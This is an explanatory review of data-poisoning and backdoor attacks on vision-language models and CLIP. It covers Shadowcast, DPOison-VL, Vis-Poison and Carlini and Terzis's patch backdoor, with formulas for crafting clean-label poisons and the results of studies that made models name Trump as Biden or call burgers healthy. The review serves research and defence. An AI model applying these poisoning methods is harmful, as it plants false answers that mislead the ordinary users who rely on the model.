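# How poisoned vision-language models produce false or inappropriate captions and answers

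## How vision-language models are trained and what poisoning can change

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and writes text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, ask questions about documents and charts, and chat about whatever a phone camera is pointing at. Developers train these models on large collections of images paired with text, much of which comes from the open web or from outside contributors. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves as the attacker wants.

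Early experiments on poisoned image-and-text models mostly measured failures in image search, where a query brings up the wrong picture. A VLM writes sentences, so the same kind of tampering could make it fail in more ways. For example, a poisoned search engine might return a photo of a burger and fries for the query "healthy lunch". Given the same photo, a poisoned VLM might call the meal a salad or praise its vitamins. It might also describe the meal correctly and then add a line promoting a restaurant, or it might decline to answer.

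### From photograph to sentence

Most current VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small recent model in enough detail to follow the lunch photo through it. The software first resizes the photo so that its height and width are multiples of 28 pixels. The vision encoder then divides it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. A photo of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 patches. The connector, a two-layer network, merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, which leaves 256. It also converts them into the format the language model uses for words.

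That format is also a vector, because a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector called an embedding. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model therefore receives 256 vectors and a question, not the photo itself. If the encoder gives a burger the vectors that normally go with a salad, the language model can't check them against the pixels.

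Some models depart from this layout. The newer Qwen3-VL also passes features from several levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, and Shapourian and colleagues mention a line of "native" models that have no separate encoder at all. The output step is much the same everywhere. Write $I$ for the photo, $x$ for the question and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the tokens of the answer. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks on VLMs, gives the usual formula:

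$$p(y \mid x, I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, I)$$

$y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Each token's probability depends on the photo, the question and the answer so far, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary and is more likely to select tokens with higher probabilities, as *Beyond Intermediate States* (2025) explains for one family of models.

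Because of this dependence on earlier tokens, a small change can affect the rest of the answer. For example, after "This meal is", a clean model might give "unhealthy" a probability of 0.90 and "healthy" 0.05 (invented figures). Poisoning that swaps those probabilities alters one word, but a sentence that starts "This meal is healthy because" will probably go on to mention protein and vitamins. A VLM that makes an early error can therefore go on to give reasons for it, whereas an image classifier only produces a wrong label.

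Image search typically relies on CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. The search engine compares the query's vector with each stored image's vector and returns the closest images. Poisoning can therefore corrupt search rankings even when no model generates text. CLIP also matters for chat systems because many VLMs use its image encoder, or one trained in a similar way, as their own vision encoder.

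### Where outside data enters

VLM training begins with pretraining an encoder on image-text pairs. Many developers skip this step and start from an encoder that someone else has published. The Qwen Team, for instance, started from public checkpoints of the SigLIP-2 encoder, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). Any fault in a borrowed encoder carries over to the new model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which a single compromised encoder caused the models built on it to produce false descriptions, although the attacker had not altered the language model.

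Developers then connect the encoder to a language model and train further on images paired with instructions and good responses, a step called visual instruction tuning. Liu, Li and colleagues introduced the method in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) with LLaVA, an open-weight assistant (one whose parameters anyone can download and train further). They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned pictures, then trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote the responses in those examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the pictures, so a false caption could in principle have passed into a training answer.

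During this tuning, the software adjusts the model's parameters to reduce $-\log p(y \mid x, I)$, averaged over the training examples, which makes the supplied responses more probable. This quantity doesn't measure whether a response is true, so if the data pair an image of a burger with "a light, balanced meal", training raises the probability of those words just as it would for an accurate description.

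LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen, or unchanged, throughout training, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) still presents that design as the minimal template for a visual assistant. Larger projects now train the encoder too. The Qwen Team froze the encoder and language model only for a first alignment stage, then trained all the parts jointly, using about a trillion tokens in the first joint stage alone. The team drew captioned images and mixed image-text documents from websites, rewrote the captions with an earlier model of its own, and filtered advertisements and clickbait out of the documents. Such filters are meant to remove low-value pages, so they may miss poisoned examples that an attacker has made to resemble good ones.

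Preference tuning often follows. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. In the notation of Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, an example consists of an image $I$, a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. For the lunch photo the chosen response might be "a burger and fries, high in salt" and the rejected one "a balanced meal". DPO computes

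$$m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid I, x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid I, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid I, x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The margin $m$ starts at zero and grows as the model comes to favour the chosen response more strongly than the copy did. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as $m$ grows. If an attacker swaps the two responses, the same arithmetic pushes the model towards "a balanced meal". Jian and Yang note that developers gather preference data from several sources, which can include outside contributors, and their own attack leaves every preference label correct. Not every developer uses DPO: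 the Qwen Team's later training of Qwen3-VL combined supervised fine-tuning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning.

The last point of entry comes after training has ended. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model looks up documents or images in a database and answers from them. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Vis-Poison*, write this as two steps:

$$\mathcal{Z}_k = \mathcal{R}(q, \mathbb{D}), \qquad \hat{a} = \mathcal{M}(q, \mathcal{Z}_k)$$

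The retriever $\mathcal{R}$ finds the $k$ items in the database $\mathbb{D}$ most relevant to the question $q$, and the model $\mathcal{M}$ produces the answer $\hat{a}$ from the question and those items. For example, a restaurant guide might answer "Does the house burger come with a salad?" by looking up a picture of the dish. One doctored picture in the database can change the answer without changing the model's parameters. Strictly speaking, this is not training-data poisoning, but it belongs with the other cases because the user has done nothing unusual and the fault lies in data that the operator trusted.

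### What counts as poisoning, and how researchers measure it

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur, which is the easiest way to distinguish poisoning from similar attacks. An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a finished model misreads it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a finished model to ignore its safety rules. Both require a manipulated input each time. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Shadowcast* that jailbreaks for this reason leave the great majority of well-meaning users unaffected, whereas poisoned training data can change the answers to everyday questions. Some poisoned training images carry the same kind of invisible alteration as an adversarial image, and some attackers poison a model so that it will be easy to jailbreak later. These attacks still count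 as poisoning because they tamper with the system's data or parameters, not only with a single input.

Vision-language models (VLMs) hallucinate even when nobody has poisoned them. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates perceptual hallucinations, which are claims about things absent from the image, from semantic ones, which are wrong attributes, relationships or interpretations of things present in it. A clean VLM might well report a side salad next to the fries when there is none. Nobody could tell from that one answer whether the model was poisoned, so a convincing experiment compares the poisoned model with one trained on clean data. A clean model can also be wrong often. Xu and colleagues found that one described playing video games as good for physical health in about half of their test images.

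A backdoor is misbehaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists faint visual patterns, particular words or sentences, and styles of writing as possible triggers. A backdoored model might describe lunch photos correctly and insert an advertisement only when a certain pattern appears in the picture, so ordinary accuracy tests would miss the backdoor. Data poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but it can also change a model's answers without a trigger.

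Poisoned examples differ in how easily a person can spot them. A burger photo captioned "fresh garden salad" is a dirty-label poison because the image and text visibly don't match. In a clean-label poison, the image and text appear to match. For example, the attacker might take a salad photo with a truthful caption and change its pixels imperceptibly until the encoder gives the photo a vector close to that of a burger. Training on enough such pairs teaches the model to connect burger-like vectors with text about salad.

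Attackers also differ in how much they control. In a data-level attack, they only supply examples, and the developer trains on them in the normal way. In a training-level attack, they control the training or the weights. *BackdoorVLM* expresses this difference through the training objective, which is the loss on clean examples plus $\lambda$ times the loss on poisoned ones. A data-level attacker has to accept the developer's loss function and $\lambda = 1$, while a training-level attacker can choose both. Choosing both makes the backdoor easier to plant, but the attacker must still get someone to use the model, for instance by publishing it for download.

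The poison rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned. It is hard to interpret without the size of the dataset. A rate of about 1.4% meant 50 poisoned examples for Xu and colleagues, who had 3,500 clean ones, while 1% of the 20,000 clean examples in *BackdoorVLM* is 200. Studies also calculate the rate differently. Xu and colleagues divided by the number of clean examples alone, so they report 200 poisoned examples as 5.71%, although these make up 5.4% of the combined set.

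The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wanted, but studies measure it differently. For false labels, Xu and colleagues count an answer as a success if it contains the attacker's label and omits the true one. For misleading narratives, they use another language model to judge each answer. *BackdoorVLM* measures ASR with and without the trigger, since a good backdoor should score high with it and near zero without it. Liang and colleagues measure separate rates for retrieving the doctored image and for giving the false answer from it, plus an end-to-end rate that requires both and so cannot exceed either. Because of these differences, an attack with an ASR of 80% in one study may not be stronger than an attack with 60% in another.

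### Which inputs, and what goes wrong

These measures show how often an attack works. To judge who would be harmed and how, we also need to know each case's prompt-level and generation-level harm. Prompt-level harm describes whether ordinary questions cause the harm or only inputs with a trigger do. Generation-level harm describes what is wrong with the output, such as a false label, a misleading account, inserted text or a refusal. The table applies both terms to the lunch photo. Its middle column lists the typical kind of input for each output, but most of the outputs could in principle come from the other kind.

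| What the user gets | Prompt level | Generation level |
|---|---|---|
| The burger photo appears in a search for "healthy lunch" | Ordinary query | None: the ranking is wrong, but no model has written text |
| "This is a garden salad." | Ordinary question or trigger | False label |
| "This meal is rich in vitamins and supports a healthy heart." | Ordinary question | Misleading account |
| A correct description, then a line promoting a restaurant | Trigger | Inserted text |
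| "I cannot help with this image." | Trigger | Refusal |

Who is at risk and who might notice depend largely on whether a poisoned model gives harmful answers to ordinary questions or only when the input contains a trigger. If ordinary questions about burgers, for example, produce harmful answers, anyone who photographs a burger and asks about it can be affected, and a tester who thinks to ask about burgers can find the problem. If a trigger is needed, that tester won't find it, but the harm occurs only when someone adds the trigger to the input or the user includes it by accident.

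Both labels are descriptive, and they overlap. An answer that praises the vitamins may begin by calling the burger a salad, which makes it both a false label and a misleading account. The word "ordinary" also has limits. A model poisoned on junk food may still answer questions about bridges correctly, and a doctored picture in a database matters only for questions that retrieve it. Specialists also classify Shadowcast differently. *BackdoorVLM* lists it among backdoor attacks with an image trigger, while the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* classes it as data poisoning that works on benign inputs. The survey's description fits better because Xu and colleagues tested their models on unaltered photographs, and if a burger counted as a trigger, nearly any picture could.

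## Wrong search results and wrong labels from poisoned CLIP models

CLIP learns from images and their captions, and its training does not check whether the captions are true. An attacker who adds photos of aeroplanes captioned as sheep can therefore change which images CLIP associates with the word "sheep". Researchers have measured the effects on image search and image labels.

### How a mismatched pair changes the vectors

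In each training step, the two encoders turn a batch of images and their captions into vectors. The software then computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) gives the usual loss in two halves, which rest on two fractions for each pair $k$ in the batch:

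$$a_k = \frac{e^{S_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_{kj}/\tau}}, \qquad b_k = \frac{e^{S_{kk}/\tau}}{\sum_{i} e^{S_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The fraction $a_k$ compares an image with every caption in the batch, and $b_k$ compares a caption with every image. The image loss is the average of $-\log a_k$ over the batch, and the caption loss is the average of $-\log b_k$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. Both losses fall when images and captions that are paired in the training data become more similar than the other combinations, which is why researchers call this contrastive training.

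Suppose a batch contains a poisoned pair, an aeroplane photo with the caption "two lambs graze on grass", and a correctly captioned sheep photo. The lamb caption has a similarity of 0.1 to the aeroplane and 0.3 to the sheep, and $\tau$ is 0.1 (all invented figures). Counting only these two images, the fraction $b_k$ for the lamb caption is $e^1/(e^1+e^3)$, or about 0.12, and its loss is about 2.1. If the caption were paired with the sheep photo, the fraction would be 0.88 and the loss 0.13. Training therefore makes a large correction for the poisoned pair, raising the caption's similarity to the aeroplane and lowering its similarity to the sheep.

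The text encoder gives similar sentences similar vectors, so a change learned from several sheep captions can carry over to new sentences about sheep. But training on genuine pairs keeps moving sheep captions back towards sheep photos. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023) reports that genuine pairs also have an advantage because those from one category resemble each other and so change the model's parameters in similar directions. Poisoned pairs don't resemble the clean data, and training on them moves the poisoned images away from other images of the same category.

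### Sheep queries that return aeroplanes

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) tested whether poisoning could corrupt an image search. They say they were the first to study poisoning of both the image and text sides of vision-language models, and they presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023. They started from OpenAI's published CLIP and poisoned the data for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset. The attacker changed only the data and did not know the model's architecture.

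Their first dataset, Flickr-PASCAL, combined about 32,000 captioned photos from Flickr with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 photos in 20 labelled classes. The other half of PASCAL served as the test database. They used 25 poisoned samples with five captions each, or 125 pairs, for a poison rate of 0.08%. In the simplest attack, every poisoned pair matched a sheep caption with the same aeroplane photo.

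The main measure was Hit@K, the share of test queries for which a target image appears among the first K results. After poisoning, the aeroplane photo appeared in the top five for 116 of the 125 sheep texts in the test set (92.8%). The baseline was 3.2%, but it came from randomly chosen texts, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison for sheep texts. Even so, the gap is far too large for the choice of texts to explain.

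A harder version paired sheep captions with many different aeroplane photos. Yang and colleagues checked whether sheep texts would bring up aeroplane photos that were not in the training data, which requires the model to connect the two classes rather than memorise one picture. They repeated both attacks on COCO, a larger captioned dataset, with boat texts and dog photos. The table gives the baseline and then the poisoned result. Its last column is MinRank, the position of the highest-placed target image, averaged over the queries.

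| Dataset and target | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr-PASCAL, one aeroplane photo | 0% → 32.0% | 3.2% → 92.8% | 3.2% → 96.8% | 79.2 → 2.2 |
| COCO, one dog photo | 0% → 1.6% | 2.0% → 47.2% | 3.6% → 78.4% | 153.9 → 12.7 |
| Flickr-PASCAL, any aeroplane photo | 2.4% → 28.0% | 8.8% → 86.4% | 20.0% → 93.6% | 51.0 → 2.2 |
| COCO, any dog photo | 2.4% → 1.2% | 7.2% → 21.2% | 11.6% → 51.6% | 123.1 → 15.3 |

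The COCO results are clearly weaker, even though Yang and colleagues used a higher poison rate there (284 samples, or about 0.24%). When any dog photo counted as a success, a dog photo ranked first for boat queries slightly less often than in the baseline, so a user who looked only at the top result would have noticed nothing. A dog photo appeared in the top ten about half the time. One likely reason for the weaker results is that the dog photos had more images to compete with. The COCO test database held 3,900 images, including 50 real boat photos, whereas the PASCAL half held 500 images, including 25 of sheep.

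Success also varied with the classes involved. In a third attack, Yang and colleagues planted two false links in one model. On Flickr-PASCAL, searches with sheep texts returned an aeroplane in the top five 86.4% of the time, but searches with sofa texts returned a bird only 24.8% of the time, against a baseline of 15.2%. When they tried every combination of the 20 classes, photos of people were the hardest target. Many pictures filed under "chair" or "monitor" also show people, so the dataset contained more real examples of people than were labelled as such.

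Ordinary searches still worked. On Flickr-PASCAL, the correct image appeared in the top ten for 97.1% of queries with the clean model and for 95.4% to 97.3% with the poisoned ones, so an operator who tested only general search quality would probably have missed the attack. When the model was poisoned on a different caption dataset, sheep texts still returned aeroplane images from PASCAL in the top five 88.0% of the time. However, one round of fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this false link.

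Yang and colleagues open their paper with a more alarming hypothetical example, in which a user searches for pictures of a child playing with a dog and gets violent, sexual or racist ones. They did not test this case, and their measured results concern sheep, boats, sofas and other everyday classes. The method doesn't depend on what the target picture shows, so it might well work with offensive images, but those images would have to be in the search database and get past any content filter.

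### From a wrong search result to a wrong label

CLIP can label images without any training on labelled examples, a use that *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, calls zero-shot classification. The software writes a short text for each possible label, such as "a photo of a sheep", and picks the text most similar to the image. Search works the other way round. If $D$ is the image database, $C$ is the set of labels and $t_c$ is the text for label $c$, then

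$$\text{top result}(t) = \arg\max_{I \in D} S(I, t), \qquad \text{label}(I) = \arg\max_{c \in C} S(I, t_c)$$

Search and labelling both use CLIP's similarity scores between images and text. A poisoned pair that brings an aeroplane photo closer to sheep captions can therefore make the photo appear in searches for sheep and get it labelled "sheep".

Wrong search results and wrong labels don't always occur together, though. Suppose the poisoned model gives the aeroplane photo a similarity of 0.31 to "sheep" and 0.33 to "aeroplane", while the best real sheep photo scores 0.30 for "sheep". A search for sheep returns the aeroplane first, but the classifier still labels it correctly. The label changes only if the photo's similarity to "sheep" rises above 0.33. Hit@K therefore doesn't measure how often labels are wrong.

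In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) had already measured how often poisoning makes CLIP models give a photo the wrong label. They trained models from scratch on 3 million captioned images from the web. For each test, they picked a photo and a wrong label from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, then added the photo to the training data with captions that mentioned the wrong label. With three poisoned image-caption pairs in the 3 million, the models gave the photo that label 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 15 million, they did so 20% of the time.

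Training can reduce the loss on a mismatched pair by moving the image's vector towards the caption's or the caption's towards the image's, but only the first reliably mislabels the photo. The attack paired the photo with several different captions because moving one image vector is easier than moving many caption vectors.

Carlini and Terzis also planted a backdoor by putting the same small patch on many unrelated photos and captioning them all with the target label. With 300 such images in 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded on 50% of new photos with the patch. The similarity between image vectors helps to explain this result. It was typically about 0.1 for two ordinary photos, but 0.78 for two photos with the patch. The patch moved unrelated pictures into one small region of the vector space, where they were likely to receive the same label.

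Developers also train new classifiers on the vectors from CLIP's image encoder. Carlini and Terzis tested this with a linear classifier trained on 50,000 ImageNet photos. In the single-photo attack, the linear classifier was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot classification was. With the backdoor, zero-shot classification sometimes failed when the linear classifier did not. Carlini and Terzis did not explain this difference. The attacker can influence the vector but not the component that uses it, and they say the attacker can only "hope" that this component gets the answer wrong.

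### Poisoning with better-chosen captions

The poisoned captions in these attacks mostly came straight from existing datasets. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ToxicTextCLIP* that this makes much of the poison ineffective. A caption such as "people watch the zebras from the deck of the tent" also trains the model to associate the image with people and a tent. Their method favours captions whose background suits the target class, such as a zebra on grassland or a refrigerator in a kitchen, and generates more of them with a text decoder. The captions read naturally, but each one still describes something other than its image, so these remain dirty-label poisons.

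Yao and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. They chose 24 photos, assigned each a random wrong label and wrote 35 poisoned captions per photo. The model then gave 23 of the 24 photos their assigned wrong labels, an attack success rate of 95.83%. Yang and colleagues' method succeeded on 15 photos, or 62.5%. On a second dataset of the same size, Yao's method succeeded on 22 photos and Yang's on 16.

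Twenty-four photos is a small sample, and the models were poor classifiers even without poisoning. The first labelled only 33.4% of clean images correctly, and the second only 11.0%. These results are good evidence that careful wording helps the attacker, but weaker evidence of how often the attack would succeed against a well-trained CLIP model, such as the original, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs.

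The same approach can plant a backdoor in a search engine. Yao and colleagues paired boat photos with captions about other things, each ending in a trigger phrase. When they later added the phrase to unrelated queries, a boat photo was the top result 98.68% of the time (Hit@1), compared with 64.41% for random captions with the same phrase and 0.38% for a clean model. Ordinary users are unlikely to type the phrase by accident, so the harm to ordinary searches is narrower than in the sheep attack, where any normal query about sheep could bring up an aeroplane.

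Some existing defences weakened the mislabelling attack without stopping it. RoCLIP matches each image with the most similar caption in a pool instead of training directly on the supplied pairs. The attack still succeeded 70.83% of the time against RoCLIP on the first dataset, and 75.00% of the time against CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data.

### Why generated text needs its own evidence

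Later papers on defending CLIP also define the harm as a wrong label rather than a wrong written answer. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) and *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) both describe a targeted attack as one that makes the model misclassify a particular image. *Semantic Shield* (2024) reuses the class attacks of Yang and colleagues, pairing dog photos with boat captions.

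A zero-shot label is the text closest to the image, so if the closest text is wrong, the label is wrong. A vision-language model has more steps between the image and the answer. Most such models keep only CLIP's image encoder, so any damage to its text encoder is left behind. This could matter a lot, because Yang and colleagues found that poisoning could create the false link by changing either encoder alone. Hit@5 on Flickr-PASCAL was 85.6% with the text encoder frozen during poisoning and 79.2% with the image encoder frozen. When both encoders are free to change, some of the effect may be in the text encoder, which most vision-language models leave out. Their main comparison suggests that the image encoder changes more, but five repeated runs on Flickr-PASCAL suggest that the text encoder does.

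The connector and language model could also weaken the effect. CLIP's contrastive loss uses one vector for the whole image, but many chat models use a separate vector for each patch, and poisoning may not change the patch vectors similarly. Developers then train the connector on images with mostly accurate captions, which might correct for some of the altered vectors. The linear classifier sometimes resisted Carlini and Terzis's backdoor, which suggests that this weakening is possible, although a linear classifier is much simpler than a language model.

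The opposite could also happen, because the language model can't check the vectors against the photo and may build on an early error. We can't tell which effect is stronger from the search and classification numbers. Finding out requires putting a poisoned encoder into a chat system and reading the answers, as the BadVision experiments did.

Yao and colleagues made one small check of generated output using CLIPDraw, a program that uses CLIP to turn text into drawings. When they asked for a cat and added the trigger phrase, the drawing made with the backdoored model matched "boat" with a probability of 100%, against 13.59% for a clean model. The model poisoned with mislabelled single photos still produced a cat when asked for one. This shows that a backdoor in CLIP can affect a system built on it, but CLIPDraw produces pictures and relies on the text encoder to interpret the request, whereas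 a captioning system produces sentences and relies on the image encoder.

*Object-oriented backdoor attack against image captioning* (2024) gives more direct evidence that poisoned data can corrupt generated sentences. The attacker altered some of a captioning model's training images but could not interfere with the training itself. The resulting model described ordinary images normally but wrote sentences unrelated to the picture when an image carried the trigger. Because the model learned this behaviour from its own training examples, the experiment doesn't show whether a CLIP encoder poisoned earlier would have had the same effect.

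## False answers to ordinary questions: Shadowcast and DPOison-VL

Poisoning CLIP alters its encoders, which may or may not affect a chat system built on them. Shadowcast, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes a VLM's written answers without changing its vision encoder. It uses clean-label poison and needs no trigger, so a user who uploads an unaltered photo and asks a normal question may get a false answer.

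In October 2026, Jian and Yang showed that preference tuning is vulnerable to a similar attack, which they call DPOison-VL. Other researchers who tested Shadowcast under different conditions reported success rates from 0% to over 90%, so the evidence that it works is less settled than the original results suggest.

### How a truthful caption can teach a false answer

To make a VLM call burgers healthy, a Shadowcast attacker starts with photos of food that really is healthy. The attacker has a VLM caption each photo, then has a language model rewrite the caption to emphasize the health benefits, because a plain caption might list the avocados and tomatoes without saying that they are healthy. The final caption still describes the photo accurately, so a person who checked the pair would find nothing wrong.

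The attacker then alters the photo. Xu and colleagues write $x_d$ for the photo of healthy food, $x_o$ for a photo of a burger and $x_p$ for the poisoned photo. They look for the $x_p$ that solves

$$\min_{x_p} \|F(x_p) - F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p - x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

$F$ is the vision encoder, and $F(x_p)$ and $F(x_o)$ are its outputs for the poisoned photo and the burger. The attacker minimizes the expression on the left, which is the straight-line distance between these outputs. The condition on the right keeps the poisoned photo looking like healthy food by limiting the change to any pixel value to $\epsilon$, which Xu and colleagues set at about 3% of the full range.

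An example with two-number vectors shows the effect (all figures are invented, and real vectors are far longer). The salad photo starts at (0.2, 0.8) and the burger photo is at (0.9, 0.1), a distance of 0.99. The alteration moves the salad photo to (0.8, 0.2), only 0.14 from the burger, though a person still sees a salad. In training, the language model receives (0.8, 0.2) with a text about fibre and vitamins, and learns to make that text more probable for that input. When a user later uploads a real burger, the language model receives a vector close to (0.9, 0.1), so praise for fibre and vitamins becomes more probable there too.

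Shadowcast is a data-level attack that requires a copy of the vision encoder but not of the language model. Xu and colleagues chose images and text that visibly match because instruction-tuning datasets are usually of much higher quality than raw web data, so a mismatch would be easier to notice.

### Trump taken for Biden, and an engine fault taken for low fuel

Xu and colleagues tested the four false answers in the table. They call the first two label attacks, because the model gives the wrong name, and the last two persuasion attacks, because the model gives a misleading account.

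| What the photo shows | What the attacker wants the model to say | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | "Who is this person?" |
| A check-engine light | A low-fuel light | "What does this warning light mean?" |
| A hamburger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | "Is the food in the image healthy?" |
| Children playing video games | An activity that is good for physical health | "Is this activity good for physical health?" |

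Shadowcast mainly attacked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The clean training set held 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions, and the researchers added between 5 and 200 poisoned pairs. They trained the language model with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each task, they then questioned the model on 200 photos that they had not used to make the poison.

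With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the training set, the label attacks succeeded on more than 60% of the test photos. With more than 50 pairs, the model misidentified Trump as Biden over 95% of the time and the engine light as the fuel light over 80% of the time. Its answers were confident full sentences. For example, its response to a question about a check-engine light was that the fuel level was low and the vehicle needed refuelling soon.

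The warning-light error is probably the more harmful of the two. Most people can recognise Donald Trump and would notice the mistake. A driver who asks what a warning light means presumably doesn't know, and might buy fuel and drive on with an engine fault.

Xu and colleagues tested the models on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about photos. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean one, so these general tests did not reveal the poisoning. The attack had similar results when the researchers reworded the questions, using three versions per task that had not appeared in training. It also worked on a second model, MiniGPT-v2, with a success rate above 50% from 50 poisoned pairs.

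These tests do not show how far the error spreads. GQA and VizWiz cover a wide range of subjects, so a model could keep its score and still misidentify other politicians or dashboard lights. Xu and colleagues did not report answers about these related subjects. An error that spread to every warning light would be easier to detect than one confined to a single symbol.

### How persuasive the persuasion attacks were

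An answer can praise a burger as healthy without using the words "healthy food", so searching for a phrase would undercount successful persuasion attacks. Xu and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, decide whether each answer called the food or activity healthy. To check its judgments, they had 11 people read 270 answers for each of the two tasks. They agreed with the model 99% of the time, so the counting looks reliable.

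The video-game counts are harder to interpret because the clean model already called gaming healthy in about half the test photos. If a poisoned model did so in 90% of them (an invented figure), the attack success rate would be 90%, but the poison would have added only about 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues describe the clean model as neutral on the subject, though it might be fairer to call it inconsistent. Such a model may be easier to push in one direction than one that reliably gives the right answer, so the junk-food task is the better test of whether poisoning can reverse an answer.

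In the published examples from that task, the clean model describes a burger and fries as high in calories, unhealthy fats and sodium. The poisoned model describes the meal as healthy and lists fresh tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. Its answer about another burger mentions broccoli. These answers mislead partly by getting the contents of the meal wrong, which a user with the plate in front of them might notice. The 11 raters also scored how well each answer fitted its picture, and their scores for the junk-food task fell slightly after poisoning.

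The raters found the poisoned answers about as coherent as the clean ones, which shows that the poisoned model writes fluent, well-argued falsehoods. Xu and colleagues also take this as evidence that the answers can subtly persuade people, but their survey did not measure whether anyone believed the answers or ate differently as a result. They told raters to ignore whether the health claims were true. A sample rating gave full marks for coherence to a false answer that offered reasons, and three out of five to a short, correct statement that hamburgers are not healthy food.

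### Weaker results with a different encoder

In those experiments, the attacker used the same encoder as the model under attack. This is often realistic because many developers build on public encoders, but an attacker who targets a private model would have to guess which encoder it uses. Xu and colleagues simulated this second case by making poisoned images with InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2 and using them to train LLaVA-1.5. These models have different encoders, connectors and language models.

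The attacks were less effective when transferred to another model, but they generally still worked, and adding more poison usually made them more successful. The exception was the junk-food task with images made on MiniGPT-v2, where more poison did not consistently increase success. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack transfers because different image encoders tend to share weaknesses, as earlier research on adversarial images found. If so, a transferred attack's success depends on how similar the two encoders are, which the attacker may be unable to check.

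### A benchmark that found no effect

In November 2025, *BackdoorVLM* reported a 0.0% success rate for Shadowcast on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL at a poison rate of about 1%. By contrast, Xu and colleagues had achieved a success rate above 60% on LLaVA-1.5 with a similar poison rate.

The benchmark used a stranger target, with poison meant to make the models call a car a banana. *BackdoorVLM* attributes the failure to Shadowcast's design, which it says was for swapping concepts within "similar semantic domains" and does not transfer well across categories. The original tasks fit that description, since Xu and colleagues swapped one politician, warning light, meal or children's activity for another.

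The distance between concepts could matter in at least two ways. A 3% alteration may be enough to give a photo of Biden the vector of a photo of Trump, but too small to give a banana the vector of a car. The language model may also resist the false link, since "the banana is stopped at a traffic light" is a much less probable sentence than one with the wrong politician in it. The second reason can't be the full explanation, because another attack in the same benchmark, which used a visible image trigger, got LLaVA-1.5 to say "banana" 70.2% of the time.

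*BackdoorVLM* did not try a closer pair, such as a car and a lorry, to test its explanation, and its experiment differed from the original in other ways. Its clean dataset was almost six times as large, at 20,000 examples, but this is unlikely to explain a complete failure because the benchmark also used about 200 poisoned examples, four times as many as Xu and colleagues needed for their strongest results. The training method may matter more. *BackdoorVLM* retrained all the parameters of the language model and connector, whereas Xu and colleagues used LoRA. In a separate test with a trigger, the benchmark's own models learned the car-to-banana swap better with LoRA (82.3%) than with full retraining of the same parts (64.8%). A gap of that size could weaken Shadowcast, but it could hardly explain a drop from 60% to nothing.

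Correctly labelled photos of cars may be another reason. *BackdoorVLM* kept them in the training data for its concept swaps so that the models would output "banana" only when a trigger was present. But Shadowcast has no trigger apart from the car itself, so every correctly labelled car trains the model against the attack. If the Shadowcast run included those photos, as the description of the dataset implies, it was a harder test than the original. It may also have been more realistic, because large training sets usually contain many correctly labelled pictures of any common object.

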